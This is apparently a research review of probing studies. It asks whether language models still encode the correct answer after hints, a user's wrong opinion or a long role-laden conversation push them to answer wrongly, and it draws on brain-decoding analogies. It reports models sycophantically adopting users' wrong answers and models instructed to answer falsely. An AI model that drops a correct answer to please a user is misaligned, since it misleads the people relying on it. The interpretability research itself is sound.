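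Lampinen et al. and von Klinski et al. both tested Gemma 3 27B and trained probes on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly. Lampinen et al.'s probe inverted after a long conversation about chakras, while von Klinski et al.'s kept an AUROC of at least 0.900 under one-line character prompts. Running von Klinski et al.'s probe on the chakras conversation would help explain the difference. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, the inversion would have come from how Lampinen et al.'s probe was trained. If it inverted too, the conversation must have changed Gemma's activations in a way that a one-line prompt doesn't. Checking whether Gemma then reasoned from its new answers would help show whether its verdict had changed or it was playing a role.

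## Whether the original answer is gone or still readable in another form

Neuroscientists also train classifiers under one condition and apply them unchanged under another, and they sometimes get below-chance scores. Some conclude that the brain has kept the information in a reversed form, whereas Joswin and colleagues concluded that the model had erased the information. The brain studies also train a second classifier in the new condition. Like a refitted probe, it can be used to test whether the information is gone.

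### Opposite codes in the brain

In *Current and future goals are represented in opposite patterns in object-selective cortex* (2018), van Loon, Olmos-Solis and colleagues studied how the brain separates current from future goals. They scanned 24 people who searched two displays in a row. One target was always the same flower, and the other was a cow, a dresser or a skate. A cue told participants which target to look for first, so the cow, for example, was either the current goal or something to remember for later.

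The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the three categories using activity in a part of the visual cortex that responds to objects. Chance accuracy was 33.3 percent. They tested each classifier within its own condition and across conditions, and set out in advance how they would interpret the cross-condition scores.

| Score across conditions | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 33.3% | Current and future goals have similar patterns |
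| About 33.3% | The patterns are unrelated |
| Below 33.3% | The patterns are systematically opposite |

Before the first search, scores across conditions were well above chance. During the first search, they fell reliably below chance in both directions of transfer. A classifier trained and tested on future goals still scored above chance then, so the scans contained information about the object participants were saving for later.

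The within-condition result is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.035 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The below-chance transfer is stronger evidence (p ≤ 0.001) and by itself implies that the activity depended on the remembered object. A second experiment included objects that participants could forget, and these showed no reversal, so having recently seen a cow is not enough to produce the opposite pattern.

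The classifier's options in this experiment did not include a rival answer. Participants looked for a flower while keeping the cow in mind, but the classifier could choose only between cow, dresser and skate. Suppose it scored them −2, 1 and 1. It would never choose "cow", but anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the right answer every time by picking the lowest score. Accuracy can therefore fall below chance when the original answer is still fully readable and nothing has replaced it.

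### Testing for a full reversal

A below-chance score could mean that the same pattern has changed sign or that a partly different pattern has appeared. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) devised a test for this in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*. Nine people heard sequences of five sounds, the last of which either matched the first four or differed from them, while 306 sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The researchers trained a separate classifier at each moment to tell the two kinds of sequence apart, then applied it to every other moment.

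A classifier trained 114 milliseconds after the last sound had an AUROC of 70.7 percent at that moment and 34.3 percent at 200 milliseconds. Flipping its later predictions would give 65.7 percent. If the pattern had changed sign but kept its strength, the flipped score should have matched the 70.7 percent. Across the nine participants, the original scores were significantly higher than the flipped scores (p = 0.024), so King and colleagues concluded that the reversal was only partial.

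A complete reversal could also fail this test if the signal had become weaker by 200 milliseconds. It would be fairer to compare the flipped score with that of a classifier trained at the later moment. With t for the training time and t′ for the later one, a complete reversal would give

1 − AUROC(t, t′) ≈ AUROC(t′, t′)

where the first time in each bracket is when the classifier was trained and the second is when it was tested. If the classifier trained at the later moment does clearly better, the brain activity contains information that the original classifier doesn't use, even in reverse.

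King and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on the signal's strength. A single pattern that changes smoothly from positive to negative has to pass through zero, and at that moment even a newly trained classifier should be at chance. Theirs stayed above chance throughout the interval. This suggests that a second pattern carried the information during the change, though averaging over nine people could hide brief drops that happened at different times in different people.

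Both checks would work across the layers of a language model. If a refitted probe falls to chance at the same layer where the frozen probe crosses 0.5, a single direction has probably changed sign. If the refitted probe stays accurate there, other directions must carry the answer. Comparing the scores is less useful when both are close to 1. This happened in the secret-bit game, even though the ally-trained and mixed probes were far from pointing in opposite directions.

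Researchers still disagree about what causes such reversals in the brain, or don't know. King and colleagues suggest that the regions active at first may later be inhibited, but their sensors could not distinguish this from a reversed flow of current. Ten years later, Ambrus wrote in *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* (2024) that the causes were "not yet understood". Ambrus had trained classifiers on data from several EEG experiments to tell familiar from unfamiliar items, then tested them on recordings of people looking at faces. Some scored significantly below chance from about half a second after the face appeared.

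This happened with faces and objects that participants had learned in the laboratory, but not with celebrities or music they already knew. The reason might be that the laboratory memories were recent or weak. But only the laboratory participants were asked directly whether they recognised the item, so the task could equally be the reason. Brain research therefore supports "reversed but preserved" as a real possibility, but does not show when to expect it.

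### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Several studies have trained probes to find the correct answer on questions that a language model gets wrong. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 common words. The models' accuracy ranged from 30 to 89 percent. They then trained a linear probe on all the lists together to predict the true count from last-layer activations, and scored it separately on the lists the model had miscounted.

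Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so the models couldn't answer from general knowledge. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* used a similar task, with a prompt that contains one value for each of two keys, then a long stretch of filler, then a question about the first key's value.

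| Task | Probe accuracy on the model's wrong answers | Baseline used by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 85–96%, depending on the model | 11–26% (always guessing the most common count) |
| Eight noun–action pairs | Median of 29%, highest 65% | 12.5% (guessing one of the eight actions) |
| Two keys, 256 filler tokens | 73.9% | 2% (guessing one of about 50 words) |
| Two keys, 512 filler tokens | 39.0% | 2% |

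The counting result is the most convincing. The model's wrong answer can indicate the true count, since Qwen2.5-32B tends to answer 12 for lists of 11 words and 14 for lists of 15. But the researchers trained the probe on correct answers too, and a rule that turned every 12 into 11 would fail on lists of 12 words. To be right in both cases, the probe must use information beyond the number the model is about to give.

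Results from Qwen also show that the logit lens can make an answer look erased when it is still readable. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the lens favoured the correct digit in the middle layers and a wrong digit in the late layers. A linear probe could still recover the true count at the last layer for 85 percent of the lists that Qwen got wrong.

In the two-key task, the 2 percent baseline is too low. It assumes the probe picks from about 50 words, but the prompt assigns only two of them to keys. Detecting those two words and guessing between them would give 50 percent accuracy. The probe did worse than that at 512 filler tokens. It did better at 256, but it could have done so by raising the scores of words in the prompt and lowering the score of the word the model was about to output. Neither adjustment requires the model to represent the correct value as the answer. The 73.9 percent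 accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison with the 2 percent baseline suggests.

Ravulapalli and colleagues controlled for this by changing only which noun the question asked about. The list of pairs stayed the same, so a probe that detected only the words present would have scored 12.5 percent. The probe's average accuracy on the new question was 37 points higher. When the model answered wrongly, the average margin was 20 points. Knowing the model's wrong choice can rule out one of the eight actions, but this raises the baseline only to 14.3 percent.

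The correct answer was not always readable when a model made a mistake. Two of the 14 models with enough errors to measure scored below the baseline. In Pythia-1.4B, one of the best cases, probe accuracy on wrong answers was close to chance when a later instruction replaced the original pairing and the model had to report the new one. Whether a correct answer survives therefore depends on the task and has to be measured for each one.

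Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the answer that the probe had found. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 points on average, and a push of the same size in a random direction repaired far fewer errors. The probe's answers are therefore good enough to correct the model, but this doesn't show that the model could have used its own copy of the answer. Pushing toward a correct answer supplied by the researchers also worked, and that would work even if no copy existed.

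### When a user argues for a wrong answer

Nobody had argued for a wrong answer in these tasks. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, from September 2026, comes closer to the medical experiment. It uses science questions that a model answers correctly on their own but gets wrong when the user states a wrong opinion. For each important attention head, the researchers trained separate probes for the correct answer and the user's answer. They trained new probes for the prompts with the opinion, so a probe can't fail merely because the opinion changed the activations.

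| Attention heads | Without an opinion | With a wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Early "opinion heads" | Encode neither answer strongly | Strongly encode the user's answer, but not the correct one |
| Later "answer retrieval heads" | Strongly encode the correct answer | Strongly encode the user's answer |

The later heads seem to fetch whichever answer the model is going to give. But each probe read only what one head adds to the residual stream at the final position, after the researchers reduced it to ten dimensions. That reduction could have removed a weak trace of the correct answer, and a stronger trace could still be elsewhere in the stream.

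Interventions on the early heads are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the output of four opinion heads with their output on the same question asked without the user's opinion. Agreement with the user fell from 100 to 13.5 percent, even though the opinion was still in the prompt. Switching off a single head raised accuracy from zero to as much as 44 percent. The model must still have been able to find the correct answer, because switching off a head can't supply one.

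This is good evidence that the original answer has not been erased from the network as a whole. The opinion seems to redirect the model's search for an answer without removing the information needed to answer correctly. The same should be true of the medical prompts, because the physician's hint came after the options.

The timing also suggests that a hint prevents the correct answer from forming at the final position, rather than removing it after it has formed. When the prompt contains no opinion, the logit lens first shows the correct letter clearly at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. These are the same layers at which the hinted letter took the lead in the medical experiment.

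The paper also tested objections that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?". Several heads in Llama strongly encoded the original correct answer just as the model was giving it up. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the answer, which would require them to carry information about it. However, the model's first reply was already in the conversation, so the heads might have copied the letter from there. Their activity doesn't show that the model still judged the answer correct.

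### Why a frozen MLP probe cannot settle the question

Joswin and colleagues' MLP probes were frozen, so their collapse in accuracy doesn't rule out that the model re-encoded the original answer in another form. A frozen probe can fail even when the new encoding is simple, as a small example shows.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. On questions without a hint, the first is +1 or −1 depending on the answer, and the second is always 0. Adding a hint moves the answer to the second number and sets the first to 0.

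| Answer | Clean activation | Activation with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| No | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

During training on clean questions, the weights that multiply the second number have no effect on the probe's output, so they keep their random starting values or shrink toward zero. This is true of an MLP probe of any size. After the hint, its predictions depend on those weights and could be right, wrong or constant. A linear probe refitted on the hinted questions would be perfectly accurate.

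A refitted linear probe can also miss information that is still present. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in very small networks that compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others. When training could also change how the inputs were compressed, the AUROC of a refitted linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance. The AUROC of boosted decision trees, a more flexible classifier, fell only from 0.931 to 0.722.

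The remaining information was very faint, with the length of B's contribution to the compressed numbers down from 0.2 to about 0.002. Adding random noise equal to 10 percent of the activations' usual size reduced the decision trees' accuracy to 0.502, although the same noise had barely affected it before the training. This trace rules out strict erasure, but a noisy network would find it hard to use. A study that finds an answer only with a flexible probe should therefore also report how much noise can be added before the probe no longer finds it.

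Samanta and colleagues also produced a below-chance AUROC by changing only how they read the activations, a set of four numbers. In one version of their networks, B and another feature, A, pushed the same internal score in opposite directions, and the researchers kept the compression fixed during training. Training silenced B by lowering a constant, which kept the score below zero, where the network outputs nothing. Restoring the constant raised the AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the score instead lowered the AUROC to 0.159, because A pushed the score further below zero than B did.

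### When the probe works out the answer itself

Refitting a probe has the opposite risk. The probe may succeed because it computes the answer from ingredients in the activations, although the model never did. Even a linear probe can do this. Suppose a model reads "3 + 4" and stores the two numbers a and b along separate directions u₁ and u₂, which are at right angles and have length 1. Then

(u₁ + u₂)·h = u₁·h + u₂·h = a + b

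A probe trained on sums can learn the direction u₁ + u₂ and output 7, even if the model has never added the numbers. Shuffling the training labels doesn't expose this problem. A probe trained on shuffled labels will fail because the labels have no relation to a + b, but the original probe will still have done the addition itself.

The counting study may have a version of this problem. Most common English words are a single token, so a list's length in tokens nearly determines its number of words, and a probe that detected prompt length could appear to read the word count. Testing the probe on lists whose items take different numbers of tokens distinguishes length from count. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 words predicted about 10 for every longer list, which is evidence against a simple length explanation, because the predictions of a probe that tracked length linearly should have kept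 rising.

A linear probe is less likely to compute the answer itself when the answer isn't a weighted sum of the task's inputs. When the model had to infer the secret bit, for example, no weighted sum of the quantities and the rule could give the answer, so a linear probe could succeed only after the model had combined them. Looking up one of eight pairs has a similar structure, because the question determines which pair matters.

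If the probe computes the answer itself, it should also succeed on the activations of a model that can't do the task, as long as they contain the necessary information. The smallest model in Ravulapalli and colleagues' experiment, Pythia-410M, answered only 11 percent of the questions correctly, and its probe followed changes in the question no better than guessing. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, probe accuracy on wrong answers tended to be higher in models that did better on the task. Both results suggest that the probes depended on what the models had already computed.

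A linear probe could hardly learn medicine from a few hundred exam questions, but it could more easily learn quirks of the exam, such as correct options tending to be longer or more specific. Fitting the same probe to a much weaker model on the same questions would show how much such clues could contribute to the probe's accuracy.

### Refitting the probe on the medical hints

A direct test in the medical experiment would be to train a new probe on questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, using the correct letters as labels, and test it on other such questions. The model's output is always wrong on these questions, so the probe can't succeed just by reading the output. It can still learn to rule out the hinted letter and guess among the other three, so if the letters are equally common, its accuracy should be compared with 33 percent rather than 25.

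If the refitted probe clearly beats that baseline, applying it unchanged to questions without a hint would show what kind of copy of the original answer it has found. Van Loon and colleagues used the same two-way transfer.

| Refitted probe on questions without a hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Well above chance | The original probe missed or outweighed a signal that was there all along |
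| About chance | The hint moved the answer into a different form |
| Well below chance | The hint reversed the pattern for the correct answer |

If the refitted probe did not beat the baseline, the result would be harder to interpret, because a probe trained on so few questions might miss a real signal. To check this, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on an equally small set of questions without hints. If that probe succeeds and the other fails, the correct letter is at least much harder to read at that layer and position after the hint. The researcher would have to test other positions separately.

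### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

Joswin and colleagues also describe an example in which a model reasons to the correct answer in writing and then gives the wrong letter. This shows that a model can work out the right answer despite a hint, and it fits the idea that the hint mainly affects the final choice.

But this is only one example, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use each written step as it continues. It can therefore derive the answer again from the question, even if no trace of the answer remained at the position where a probe had failed. In the list-counting experiments, Ait Hou and colleagues made Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B list the items one by one before answering, and accuracy rose to between 98 and 100 percent. The models could have counted again, so the improvement doesn't show that they recovered the count the probe had found.
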